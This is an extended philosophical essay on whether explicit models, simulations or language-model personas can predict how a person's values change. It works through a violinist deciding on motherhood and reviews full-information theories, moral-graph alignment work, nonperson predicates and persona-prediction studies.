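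Karni and Vierø infer a utility for x from the person's choices. A high utility indicates excitement about the unknown, and a low one indicates fear. This measures how the person feels about discovery now, and she may be wrong about what she will find. For example, a nervous person could come to love something she dreaded discovering.

Steele and Stefánsson want the number to reflect the value of what the person finds. They add a "catch-all" to the decision, which stands for whatever relevant possibilities she can't specify. Suppose Ruth values a childless life at 3 whatever happens. She thinks there is an 80% chance that parenthood will turn out in one of the ways she can describe, which she values at 5 on average, and a 20% chance of the catch-all. If c is the value of parenthood in that case, the expected value of having a child is

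0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × c = 4 + 0.2c.

This is more than 3 whenever c is above −5. If Ruth weighs her options this way and still prefers to stay childless, an observer can infer that she puts c below −5.

Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle they call Awareness Reflection to help Ruth choose a value for c. She should ask how someone exactly like her, but more aware, would value the outcome, and adopt that value. If she isn't sure, she should take the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Say she thinks a more aware Ruth would be equally likely to put c at 8 or at −10. Then c is −1, the expected value of having a child is 3.8, and she should have the child.

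Ruth can base the probabilities on people like her who have had the experience and on her own past decisions. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggested learning from experience in this way, but with the pessimistic rule that surprises are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson think people can learn something more specific, such as that surprises after a career change are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad.

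This is a sensible way to decide without knowing everything relevant, and it uses more evidence than a general attitude to surprises would. But the principle applies only if Ruth's awareness grows and nothing else makes her judgement worse. Steele and Stefánsson accept that it may rarely apply. For experiences that also change a person's values, they advise deferring only to the more enlightened of one's possible future selves, however unlikely those selves are. Ruth would then need to know which changes count as enlightenment, which is the question of warrant again. If she thought she had only a 5% chance of becoming an enlightened mother, she would ignore the other 95% of her possible futures when valuing the catch-all.

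The catch-all also puts a value on what is unknown without describing it. Ruth might learn from it that the unknown part of parenthood is worth −1 on average, but the −1 wouldn't help anyone predict whether that part would make her want to stop touring, move closer to her parents or have a second child.

### Borrowing the list from other people

The modeller may know about values that Ruth doesn't, because other people already hold them. Any parent could have told her about the tiredness that still lets people function. Researchers could interview a thousand parents and add everything they care about to the list before Ruth has had any of the experiences.

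Dietrich and List's model can include values a person cannot yet conceive if it ranks alternatives as she perceives them. Someone who can't tell a café latte from an Australian flat white will be indifferent between them, even though the modeller lists them as two drinks. If she learns to tell them apart, she may come to prefer one. In the same way, a modeller could list a property that Ruth can't yet perceive and let it affect her preferences only after the birth.

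The modeller might not even need to name the property. A network trained on many parents' choices could learn a pattern nobody had a word for, if enough of the parents acted on it.

This reply removes much of the problem for parenthood, which billions of people have been through. It works less well for the weights. Other parents can tell the modeller that a property exists, but they may disagree about how much it matters, and Ruth's record contains no choices that depended on it. In the example with eight combinations, the modeller would learn the name of the third property from their reports but would still have to decide which of the six rankings was Ruth's.

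The reply also fails for values that are new to everyone. A person with a sense that no human had ever had would have nobody to ask. A civilisation that wanted to know what it will care about in a few centuries would have nobody to ask either, so this is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Modellers could study how people came to hold new values in the past, but they might learn only how often new values arise, not what the next ones will be.

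Some values may also be too personal for anyone to describe in advance. Ruth would come to care about, among other things, a particular child who doesn't exist yet. A modeller can include "my own child, whoever that turns out to be", and this may be enough to predict that she will turn down long tours. It isn't enough to predict the values that depend on who the child is. If her child is deaf, she might come to care deeply about sign language and the people who use it.

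Other parents of deaf children hold that value too, so the modeller could add it to the list. But each yes-or-no property added doubles the number of possible combinations. Twenty properties make more than a million, and few of the parents in any survey would share Ruth's combination. If the values of the properties simply add up, the modeller needs only twenty weights, and the survey could be very informative. But if having a deaf child changes what music means to a violinist, the modeller needs evidence from violinists with deaf children, and there may be hardly any.

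### Would a simulation need a list?

Someone building a simulation of Ruth would not need to list her possible values, because her later values would result from the mental processes the simulation reproduces. Similarly, programmers of weather simulations write rules for pressure, temperature and wind, and hurricanes form without a rule of their own. A faithful simulation could therefore produce a value that nobody had thought of, or a combination of values that nobody else has.

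The simulated mother would also come close to the adviser Steele and Stefánsson recommend, someone "exactly like herself except being more aware", but she would be short of sleep and attached to her child too. Ruth would have to decide whether those changes made the simulated mother a better or worse judge.

The builder would still have to supply the world around Ruth. If the simulation includes only a scripted baby, partner and orchestra, she can respond only to what is in the script. She could still develop a value personal to her, but values that are new to everyone often come from inventions or from long arguments among many people. To produce those, the builder would have to simulate the other people too, which would create more possible victims.

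The researchers would then have to find out what the simulated Ruth valued. She could try to explain it, but if the value is new, they and the real Ruth may both lack the concepts to understand her. The researchers could instead offer her choices, such as one between a tour and a term at home, and record what she picked. They could then predict the real Ruth's choices without understanding her reasons, but only between options they had thought to offer.

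## Is anything lost when values are computed and not acquired by living?

Suppose a model correctly predicts that, after two years as a mother, Ruth will turn down every long tour. She then knows something true about her later values without having spent a night with a baby. Philosophers have debated for decades whether such knowledge could ever be good enough, mostly when discussing what makes a life go well for the person living it.

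### Hearing about a life and living it

On a full-information account of well-being, what is good for Ruth depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts, including what each life open to her would be like. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that John Stuart Mill gave an early version. On Mill's test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for her well-being. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is similar, though he intended it as instructions for an AI, not a definition of anyone's good.

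Sobel explains why such accounts don't simply rely on people's current desires. A woman may be desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage she wants is the one she imagines, which isn't available to her. People want an option as it really is only when their desire is informed, so the informed self needs what Henry Sidgwick called "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Sobel accepts that an account loses its best justification if it can't guarantee this forecast.

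Fifteen years earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) had argued that no account could promise it and concluded that the whole approach is unworkable. The writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, a post on LessWrong. The argument depends on how the informed self learns what the various lives are like.

Ruth might learn about these lives from reports, without living any of them. But some experiences are revelations, which teach something that no description contains. If motherhood is one of these, Ruth could read every fact about it and still not know what it is like, just as Mary did not know what seeing color is like before she left the black-and-white room.

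Or she might live all the lives, one after another. But each life would change how the later ones feel, so only the first would be unaffected. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had several kisses can't find out what another would have been like as her first. Likewise, a Ruth who had raised three children in earlier lives would not be frightened on her first night with a newborn, so she would learn little from that night about what the real Ruth would go through.

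Wiping her memory after each life would solve that problem, but then her verdicts may conflict. She may prefer the orchestra after forty years in it, and motherhood after forty years as a mother. She would make each judgment without knowing the other life, and the procedure doesn't determine which one to believe.

Person simulations would work much like this last version, but with a separate copy of Ruth for each life instead of amnesia. Each copy starts out as she is today, so the first night frightens the simulated mother as it should. But no copy has lived both lives. Whoever compares the lives, whether the real Ruth or a copy, knows at least one of them only by report.

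### Why should the informed self have the last word?

Much of the appeal of full-information accounts is that they link a person's good to her own motivations. Without some such link, as Loeb (1995) observes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, it is hard to see why she should care about her good. The accounts therefore need an informed self whose wishes the actual person can recognise as in some sense her own.

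Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts the common view that people could judge their options well if they had enough information about all of them at once. To take in what very different lives are like, a person may need different traits and sensibilities. Someone who fully appreciates both a hermit's contentment and a politician's love of crowds is unlike either of them, and probably unlike Ruth. Giving Ruth all that information could turn her into somebody else, and the actual Ruth could then fairly ask why that person's wishes should decide what is good for her.

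Sobel (1994) had a related worry that the limitations full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value", in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes. Ruth cares about a performance partly because she has only one career. Someone who remembered a thousand careers might not see why any one performance mattered. Sobel also suggests that the informed self might find the actual one so pitiful that it would wish her dead. Gwern dismisses this as anthropomorphism, arguing that what overwhelms a human need not overwhelm a sufficiently powerful agent. He may be right, but this makes Rosati's objection harder to answer, because the less human the judge is, the less reason Ruth has to treat its wishes as her own.

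By 2009 Sobel was defending informed desires as the most plausible account, though he still considered the earlier objections serious. He answers the worry about alienation with ordinary cases. A person who has never tried butter pecan ice cream may not want it now, but if she would love it once she tasted it, then it suits her, and she has no reason to feel that it is alien to her. Visitors to a town ask people with similar tastes where to eat, and nobody refuses to ask for fear that the answer might produce desires that seem alien.

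The reply works for tastes because the informed person is still recognisably the same person. She was already disposed to enjoy butter pecan, and tasting it only revealed this. The reply works less well for Ruth. If years of looking after a child create her attachment rather than merely reveal it, then the violinist can learn from the mother's wishes about someone she could become. That is useful to know, but it does not show that those wishes already have authority over her.

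### Settling for a rough answer

Gwern's main reply is that Sobel sets the standard too high. In the reconstruction, every version of the informed self fails because it might judge some life wrongly. But any moral system can face a question that it can't reliably answer. Gwern imagines a bomb that will go off if a certain computer program ever halts. No general method can tell, for every program, whether it halts, so a utilitarian trying to defuse the bomb may get it wrong too. Nobody thinks this refutes utilitarianism, so the chance of error shouldn't refute full-information accounts either.

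This is more convincing for an estimate than for a definition. If Ruth's good is defined as whatever her fully informed self would want, and no such self is possible, the theory leaves her good undefined. Someone who only wants to predict what Ruth will care about does not have this problem. She will have some values in five years whether or not a fully informed self is possible, and a forecast that is usually close to them may be worth having.

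Gwern also summarises three academic defences of full-information accounts. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs, using a points system to handle ties and circular rankings. He accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, and points out that people rank ice cream flavours on no better basis. Beaulieu argues against Rosati that a person with a good enough memory could appreciate several viewpoints, and that changes in someone's desires as she learns more are welcome. Anton Tupa goes further and doubts that knowing what something is like is itself evaluative in any important sense. If he is right, an informed judge could assess a life correctly from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it.

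Tupa's position would suit an explicit model well, because such a model contains only facts. But the facts would have to include how strongly Ruth would come to care about her child, and that is the hard one to find out. If the only way to find it out is to reproduce the experience, Tupa's judge still needs a simulation, although the judge never has to undergo it.

One reader of Gwern's post, torekp, suggests an alternative to simulation. Researchers could look for the causes that change people's desires as they learn more, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, and for the features of human psychology that make people respond to them. If a theory of these causes explained enough, researchers could consult the causes directly instead of imagining what better-informed versions of a person would want. Such a theory would amount to an explicit model of value change. If equally well-informed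 versions of a person still disagreed about which of two lives was better, torekp would say that neither is better for her. An explicit model could represent the same result by giving a range of later values instead of a single answer.

### The student who wants to love music

In all these accounts the person learns what a life is like and her desires respond. The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks this leaves out aspiration, her term in the 2018 book *Aspiration* for working to acquire a value that one doesn't yet fully grasp.

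Callard's main example concerns two students in a music appreciation class, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would happily take one without understanding music. Jane also wants a good grade, but she would reject any way of getting it that didn't help her to appreciate music. She doesn't yet appreciate it as she hopes to. She can't explain to her own satisfaction what she expects to get out of the class, and she has to keep herself listening with promises of chocolate or daydreams about walking into a concert hall as someone who loves the music.

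Callard asks what reason Jane acts on. If Jane said she listened because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming a love she doesn't have, but if she mentioned only the grade, she would sound like Brad. Callard's answer is that Jane acts on a single "proleptic" reason, which includes both something that appeals to her now, such as the grade or the chocolate, and the value that will move her once she has learnt to love music. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that learning to value something can't be analysed as satisfying values one already has, so she thinks nobody could arrive at Jane's reason by extrapolating rationally from her present desires.

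If Callard is right, this is a problem for theories that start from what a person wants now and correct her mistakes. It is less of a problem for prediction, because a model only has to predict that Jane will later love music, not show that this love follows from her present desires by good reasoning.

In an invented version of the class, Jane, Brad and a third student, Tom, all value music at 1 out of 10 when term begins, and each hour of hearing it adds 0.1. Jane listens for 50 hours and ends at 6. Brad stops after 10 hours, once his grade is safe, and ends at 2. Tom never wanted to care about music, but he lives next door to a cellist, hears 50 hours of practice through the wall and also ends at 6. A model with one measurement before the term and one after gives Jane and Tom identical records.

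A better model would have a variable for what each student is trying to become. It could predict that Jane will go on listening after her grade is safe and that Brad won't. A teacher could test this by promising everyone an A and seeing who comes back the following week. An explicit model can therefore represent aspiration, and its predictions would be worse without it. The variable would also separate Jane from Tom in the records, but it wouldn't change the prediction of how often each goes to concerts next year. Jane's love of music is partly her own achievement, while Tom's happened to him, and that is a difference in how they came to the value, not in how strongly they hold it.

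Becoming a parent can be an achievement in the same way. According to *Aspiration*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard rejects the idea that people simply decide to be changed and the change then unfolds by itself. Thomason's review, also titled *Aspiration*, explains Callard's view that people who decide to have children have usually been moving towards it for some time. They imagine it, try to find out about it and spend time with other people's children, and the decision is one step in a longer process. This suggests another reading of the finding that future mothers cared less about status before their first child was born. Some of them may already have been aspiring to parenthood. If so, a survey that treats the birth as the start of the change would miss part of it.

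Katsafanas doubts that any of this needs a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, although he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. He deliberately set out to enjoy it. Running became easier, he noticed pleasures in it that he had missed, such as a sense of control over his fatigue, and he came to love it for its own sake. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and the balance between them shifted. He also points out that reasons often combine without adding up. A good athlete wants to win and also wants opponents who might beat him, and nobody thinks this calls for a special theory. Jane has difficulty saying what she is after, but most people only partly understand their goals. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* adds that Callard's aspirants are strangely joyless, with an intellectual respect for what they pursue but no desire to do it.

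These objections are strong, and they make aspiration easier to model. If Katsafanas is right, Jane's progress is a sequence of ordinary reasons gaining and losing weight, which Dietrich and List's model or its later extensions could describe. But Katsafanas also says that he deliberately tried to make himself enjoy running and succeeded. Whichever theory of reasons is correct, his love of running is his own achievement, and that is the part of Callard's account that matters here.

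### Can a model record that a change was wise?

Jane and the jaded teacher both changed what they cared about. Most people would call Jane's change growth and the teacher's corruption, but a list of values before and after doesn't show that difference. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to build that judgement into the model.

They define a value as a set of things that someone pays attention to when choosing and that matter to her beyond their usefulness. A person picking a restaurant to meet an old friend will check that it is open, which is only useful. If she also looks for a place that allows the intimacy she cares about in a friendship, that is a value. One value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. The wiser value might clarify what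 was important about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters.

Klingefjord and colleagues tested the idea on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three difficult questions a user might ask a chatbot. One was from a parent whose ten-year-old son was always at his computer and refused to do his homework. The language model GPT-4 interviewed participants about what a good answer should attend to and summarized each person's value on a short card. It also wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Participants then judged whether the person in the story had become wiser, and where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

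Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values. Suppose people judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, and an arrow runs from each value to the wiser one. A and D each receive one arrow, so a simple count would tie them. Under PageRank's usual setting, every value starts with a score of 0.15 and passes on 85% of its total. B then scores 0.15, A scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.28, and D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39. D ranks highest because people judged it wiser than A, which they also judged wiser than B.

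Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. Those figures measure approval of the process, not whether the graph's arrows point towards wisdom. The result for one value, "Informed Autonomy", is more informative. It came from a woman who had considered having an abortion, in response to a question about abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top by PageRank, although it slipped slightly on a plain count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as some evidence that the method brings out expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. If so, people could recognise what she had learnt from facing the choice without having faced it themselves.

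Klingefjord and colleagues say more generally that participants could judge these transitions without having lived through them. The evidence is limited, because participants judged stories that the researchers had designed to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that the language model could bias the method. A good check would be whether participants reject equally persuasive stories in which people move the other way. The number of judgements was also small. Each participant saw three stories, so there were at most 1,500 judgements, or an average of no more than 15 per arrow.

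The method has two further limits in Ruth's case. It deliberately excludes what the paper calls shifts in focus, in which a person decides that something fundamentally different is important. Caring about a child doesn't clarify what Ruth valued in playing Mahler, so her main change may count as such a shift. The graph might still include a value that balances the two, such as choosing work that leaves her fully present both on stage and at home. The graph also doesn't record how a particular person moved from one value to another. The same arrow would represent Jane's change and Tom's, even though she changed through effort and he changed because of a wall.

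Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) develop the moral graph into a broader programme in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They object that a plain ranking of preferences can't show why someone holds them. A person who puts her career above her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or has given in to social pressure. They call for "thick models of value", which take a position on how values are structured without deciding which values people should have. Such a model could restrict what counts as a value, require values to connect to real situations and practices, or check that they are still useful from several points of view. It could also require each new value to demonstrably improve on an earlier one, as the moral graph does. When honesty conflicts with tact, for example, respect for the other person may improve on both, because it explains when each should come first.

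A model that met these requirements could distinguish a change that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation, which Dietrich and List's model can't do. So far this is more a research programme than a result. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", and their figure for the moral graph, which 89% found fair, comes from the 2024 study. They also list as an open question how anyone could tell whether an AI system was giving a person genuine moral help or subtly manipulating her.

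### What a simulation would restore

Someone who relies on an explicit model could lose accuracy, the evidence needed to judge whether the change is warranted, or ownership of the resulting values. A simulation helps with some of these losses more than others.

Simulating the experience helps most with accuracy, since a faithful simulation reproduces changes that an explicit model may miss. But the real Ruth would still get only a report, as she does from other parents. Suppose the simulated mother values life with her child at 9 and life in the orchestra at 4. If an equally reliable explicit model produced the same two numbers, Ruth would learn the same thing from it.

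The simulated mother's report would be much richer than two numbers, because she knows the real Ruth better than anyone, can answer her questions and can choose comparisons that will mean something to her. But if Sobel and Paul are right that some experiences can't be put into words, the report would still leave out the most important part.

Lack of acquaintance therefore favours simulation over explicit models only if the simulated mother is the judge, because she would know what motherhood is like and a model contains nobody who does. But making her the judge brings back the objections to the informed self. She has lived only one of the two lives, and the years that taught her what motherhood is like also made her a mother, so the real Ruth can ask Rosati's question about her. Copying the simulated mother's memories into the real Ruth, if it were ever possible, would give Ruth the acquaintance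 directly, but it might also give her a mother's attachments before she had decided whether to become one.

A simulation could also provide evidence about whether a change in values was warranted. Its builders could check the run to see whether the simulated Ruth changed her mind after long reflection or after a month without sleep. A model that contains only her values before and after the change has no such history, though one that followed her reasons from month to month would have some of it. Either way, someone would need a standard for telling good changes from bad ones. Participants like those in the moral graph study could apply their own standards to a simulated life as easily as to a story by GPT-4.

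Simulating a person's experience does not give the real person ownership of the resulting values. If a simulated Jane spends fifty hours learning to love symphonies, the achievement belongs to the simulated Jane. The real Jane, reading about it afterwards, has done no more than if she had read a model's output.

But she does not have to lose anything with either method. If Jane reads the forecast and then takes the class, she will come to love music by listening to it, as she would have without the forecast. Ruth can likewise use a prediction to help her decide and still acquire a mother's values by being a mother. The loss occurs when somebody acts on the computed values before the person has them. If an assistant bought Jane a season ticket to the opera in the first week of term because she would want one by the end, she would sit through performances she did not yet enjoy. The philosopher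 Peter Railton's version of the full-information account avoids this mistake because it is based on what the informed self would want the actual self to want in her present situation. A Jane who had learnt to love music would probably recommend one short concert, with a friend who could tell her what to listen for.

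## When does a detailed model become a simulation of the person?

Explicit models of Ruth tend to improve as they gain detail, but someone who keeps adding detail might end up with a simulation of her and face the fidelity-personhood dilemma again.

### Does the substitute defeat itself?

One argument concludes that explicit models can never fully replace simulations.

1. A model can predict every change in a person's values only by reproducing the processes that cause those changes.
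2. Reproducing those processes amounts to simulating the person.
3. So a model that predicted every change would be a person simulation, which is what it was supposed to replace.

Premise 1 is more plausible for exact predictions than for coarse ones. Someone who drops a marble into a bowl can predict where it will come to rest without calculating its path, because every path ends at the bottom. In a pinball machine, the ball's final position depends on every bounce. If almost every way of becoming a parent leads touring musicians to turn down long tours, a model can predict that Ruth will turn them down without knowing how her nights went. Predicting what she will then say to her conductor is much harder.

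A supporter of the premise could reply that some processes have no computational shortcut. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one by one takes 999 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total at once. Other calculations seem to have no such formula. In a system called Rule 30, a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If the row starts with a single black cell, nobody knows how to find the colour of the middle cell after a million steps without essentially working through them all. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible. If parenthood changes people through processes like this, the only way to find out Ruth's later values is to run those processes.

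Even Rule 30 allows coarse predictions, though. In the long runs that people have computed, close to half of the middle cells are black. But some coarse questions have no shortcut, such as the yes-or-no question of whether a program ever halts. So premise 1 could be true even of some simple facts about Ruth. Showing that it is would take evidence about how human values change, which the existence of irreducible processes elsewhere doesn't provide.

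Premise 2 treats a process within a person as the whole person. The astronomers who deduced Neptune needed to track Uranus's position but not its weather. A modeller might similarly reproduce how attachment to a baby grows and leave out Ruth's schooldays and her taste in films. Yudkowsky considers a related defence, that a model which abstracts over uncertain details could not be conscious, and asks how anyone could know that. An element that a programmer labels "abstract" still takes part in the computation, and the whole system may be sentient.

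The argument therefore rules out only an explicit model that predicts every change. Ruth needs far less than that, and a model could still predict the changes that matter most to her. But its builder would need some way to tell how much detail is safe.

### A test that errs only on the side of caution

In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky proposes a test he calls a nonperson predicate, which examines a computation and returns 1 or 0. It must return 1 for every computation that is a person, and may return either number for anything else. A 0 therefore means "definitely not a person", while a 1 means only "don't know".

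Suppose an AI is considering a hundred candidate models of Ruth, and three of them would be people. A cautious test clears 60 harmless models and flags the other 40, including all three that would be people. The AI loses 37 harmless models it could have used, but nobody comes to harm when it runs the 60. A second test sorts 99 of the models correctly, and its only mistake is to clear one of the three that would be people. If the AI runs that model, it could create a person and then switch her off.

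A cautious test is also easier to build than a perfect one. Its designer only needs to understand consciousness well enough to recognise some cases where it is absent, although Yudkowsky suspects that in practice nobody can resolve their confusion about only half of the problem. Even the question of whether a program halts has an easy one-sided test, because a program without loops or any other repetition must halt. A test that clears only such programs never clears one that runs for ever, though it also rejects many that halt. Designers can combine several tests, each recognising a different sort of harmless computation, because a 0 from any one of them is enough to clear a computation.

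Yudkowsky admits that he has no such test, or at least "no nontrivial ones". A trivial test flags everything as a possible person, so it never clears a person by mistake, but it never clears anything else either. A slightly better test would be enough to clear many explicit models. For example, a test could clear any calculation of fewer than 10,000 arithmetic steps, since few people would believe that a person could exist within so short a calculation. This test would clear Dietrich and List's cake example and Pettigrew's weighted averages, but would flag every large language model.

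More powerful programs are harder to clear. The LessWrong user butnaru quotes the point that a useful test must clear some very complex programs as non-persons, including ones that model humans acceptably, and adds that the test must not itself create a person. A test that ran the simulated Ruth for an hour to see whether she claimed to be conscious would already have done what it was supposed to prevent. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay also asks whether personhood is all or nothing. If it comes in degrees, the designer has to decide how much is too much, which is partly a moral decision.

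### Personas made from language models

A language-model persona lies between an explicit model and a person simulation. Its builder gives an ordinary language model a description of someone and prompts it to answer questions as that person would. Unlike an explicit model, the persona has no rules written by its builder to link the person's values to her answers, and nothing in its design copies her mental processes. The language model learned from the writing of huge numbers of people, so it may have picked up patterns no modeller would think to include.

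*ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict individuals' answers to the World Values Survey. A language model turned 232 of a person's answers into a second-person backstory. It then analysed the backstory in three separate prompts, one for the person's beliefs and reasoning, one for emotions, and one for habits of action. Each analysis produced a proposed answer to a new question, and in a final prompt the model weighed the three proposals and chose one.

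Du and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods, using 100 people and four language models. One method gave the model all 232 answers as a plain list, and the other gave it only the three answers most similar in meaning to the new question. The table shows how often each method chose the right answer. Random guessing would be right 19.4% of the time.

| Language model | All 232 answers | Three most similar | ValueSim |
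|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.8% | 40.4% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.5% | 33.7% | 41.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.9% | 25.2% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43.7% | 46.5% | 50.4% |

ValueSim was the most accurate method with all four models. According to the abstract, it improves on the method that retrieves similar answers by over 10%. The gain ranges from 3.9 to 16.2 percentage points and exceeds 10 points only for Qwen, but relative to the retrieval method's accuracy, it exceeds 10% for three models.

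Removing the three psychological prompts made predictions worse, which might suggest that imitating mental processes helps. But the average error rose much more with GPT-3.5 (from 0.264 to 0.352) than with Llama (from 0.310 to 0.322). Some of the benefit may also come from considering three proposed answers instead of one, whatever the prompts are about.

### How much do personas know about the individual?

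A persona can match many of a person's answers even if it contains little information about her. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question, and people give the same answer 90% of the time when asked again later. Predicting yes for everyone is right 80% of the time, which is 89% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers.

In one of the best-known studies in the field, Park and colleagues built agents modeled on 1,052 Americans, partly from two-hour interviews. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) point out in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that the same prediction for everybody can also score well on measures like this.

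They therefore split each answer into two parts, the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from it. If people on average rate a job abroad at 40 out of 100 and Ruth rates it at 70, her deviation is 30. In four public datasets, the language models' predictions accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in people's deviations. Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the language model in all four.

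Part of each deviation is noise, which no method could predict. Ahn and colleagues estimated how much using a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in deviations was stable, and most of that was specific to the person and the question, such as one person liking jazz more than most people do and coriander less. The persona recovered about a tenth of this specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

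More detail helped a little. In another of the datasets, the model explained 0.1% of the variation with no description of the person, 2.2% with demographics, and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. Further training on people's answers made the models worse at recovering what was specific to each person. Ridge regression, which predicts an answer from a weighted sum of the items in a person's record, explained 9.0% with the same records. In the dataset with repeated answers, it explained 15.4%, compared with 5.3% for the persona.

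Ahn and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison, because only the regression was trained on other people's answers to the same question. The result still counts against the first premise of the self-defeat argument, because a weighted sum reproduces no mental process, yet it captured more of the differences between people than an imitation of each person did.

Personas also tend to be too consistent across issues. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. A persona based partly on how Ruth votes may therefore tie her other views too closely to her vote. Common remedies, such as adding backstories or more randomness, weakened these correlations by making the answers more random. With one model, the remedies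 reduced the consistency of personas' answers over ten days to between 33% and 59% of the human level.

Populations of personas can look realistic even when no persona resembles a particular person. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told language models to answer as people who greatly valued power, tradition or another of Schwartz's ten values. The relations among the values in the models' answers had a similarity of about 0.8 to those found in people, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests the models have learned which values usually go together, but it doesn't show that they could identify which of those values Ruth holds.

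### Matching answers now and predicting them later

Ruth needs a persona that can predict how she will change, not just match her present answers. Personas that only copied people's present answers would predict no change for anyone. They could match most of people's later answers and still be wrong about everyone who changed.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) built personas from Dutch panel members' survey answers before 2023 and tested them on the same people's answers from 2023 onwards. In one of its two tasks, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the later answers with no information about the person, and 53.1% with the best kind of persona. Personas came closest to the spread of human answers on subjects such as family, religion, politics and values. They did worse on subjects such as people's social lives, where answers depend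 on lived experience or self-assessment.

The later answers came from different questionnaires than the ones in the personas' histories, so a persona could do well by inferring one stable attitude from another, without predicting any change. Jia and colleagues tested prediction across time, which is different from predicting how somebody's values will change.

Two other studies compared predicted and observed changes, but only over minutes. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in Britain rate their agreement with a claim, read three Reddit comments and rate it again. The topics were universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Six language models then role-played each participant, using that person's first rating, demographics and personality to predict the second rating.

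Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias towards higher or lower ratings. But errors in opposite directions cancel in that comparison, and the average error for an individual was between 0.64 and 0.90 points on the five-point scale. The models' opinion ratings changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no relation to those of the people they were playing. A model could therefore match a person's final opinion without responding to the comments that had persuaded that person.

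When the models also had to predict the initial ratings, all six produced significantly biased final ratings. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may build up over repeated rounds, because each round starts from the opinions the previous round produced. Simulating a persona through five years of parenthood would take a great many rounds.

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,788 Americans who discussed a controversial topic in groups of four for under half an hour. Each participant was given a "digital twin", a persona with the same demographics and starting opinion, and the twins then held the discussion themselves. The twins agreed too readily. With one model, the spread of private opinions within a group shrank by 0.34 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.10 among the people. One participant distrusted the mainstream news throughout, while their twin swung from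 one end of the scale to the other. Training the model on other groups' discussions reduced the shrinkage to 0.06.

Chuang and colleagues also tried DeGroot's model, in which each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their own and other people's. They say it predicted well how much groups converged. That is hard to reconcile with their results for public opinions, where the spread shrank by an average of 0.37 in DeGroot's model, 0.18 among the untrained twins and 0.08 among the people. So the study gives only doubtful support to the idea that a simple formula can predict how a group changes.

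Longer simulations haven't been compared with real changes in people's values. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 personas from World Values Survey respondents and placed each on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. The personas discussed topics such as retirement ages and farm water limits, averaging about six conversations each, and kept a memory of how each conversation had affected their values.

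Another language model then judged which values each persona had expressed. Under a strict criterion, a persona assigned traditional values had to lean traditional, while a lenient criterion also accepted a balanced position. "Faithful" personas expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations, and "drifted" personas had moved by the end.

| Model | Faithful (strict) | Faithful (lenient) | Drifted (strict) | Drifted (lenient) |
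|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Atif and colleagues note that the low drift resembles the stability researchers find in people's values, but they explicitly don't claim to reproduce how human values change over time. They measured drift from the values a persona first expressed, so a persona that began with the wrong values and kept them counted as stable. No persona had a child or changed careers during the simulation.

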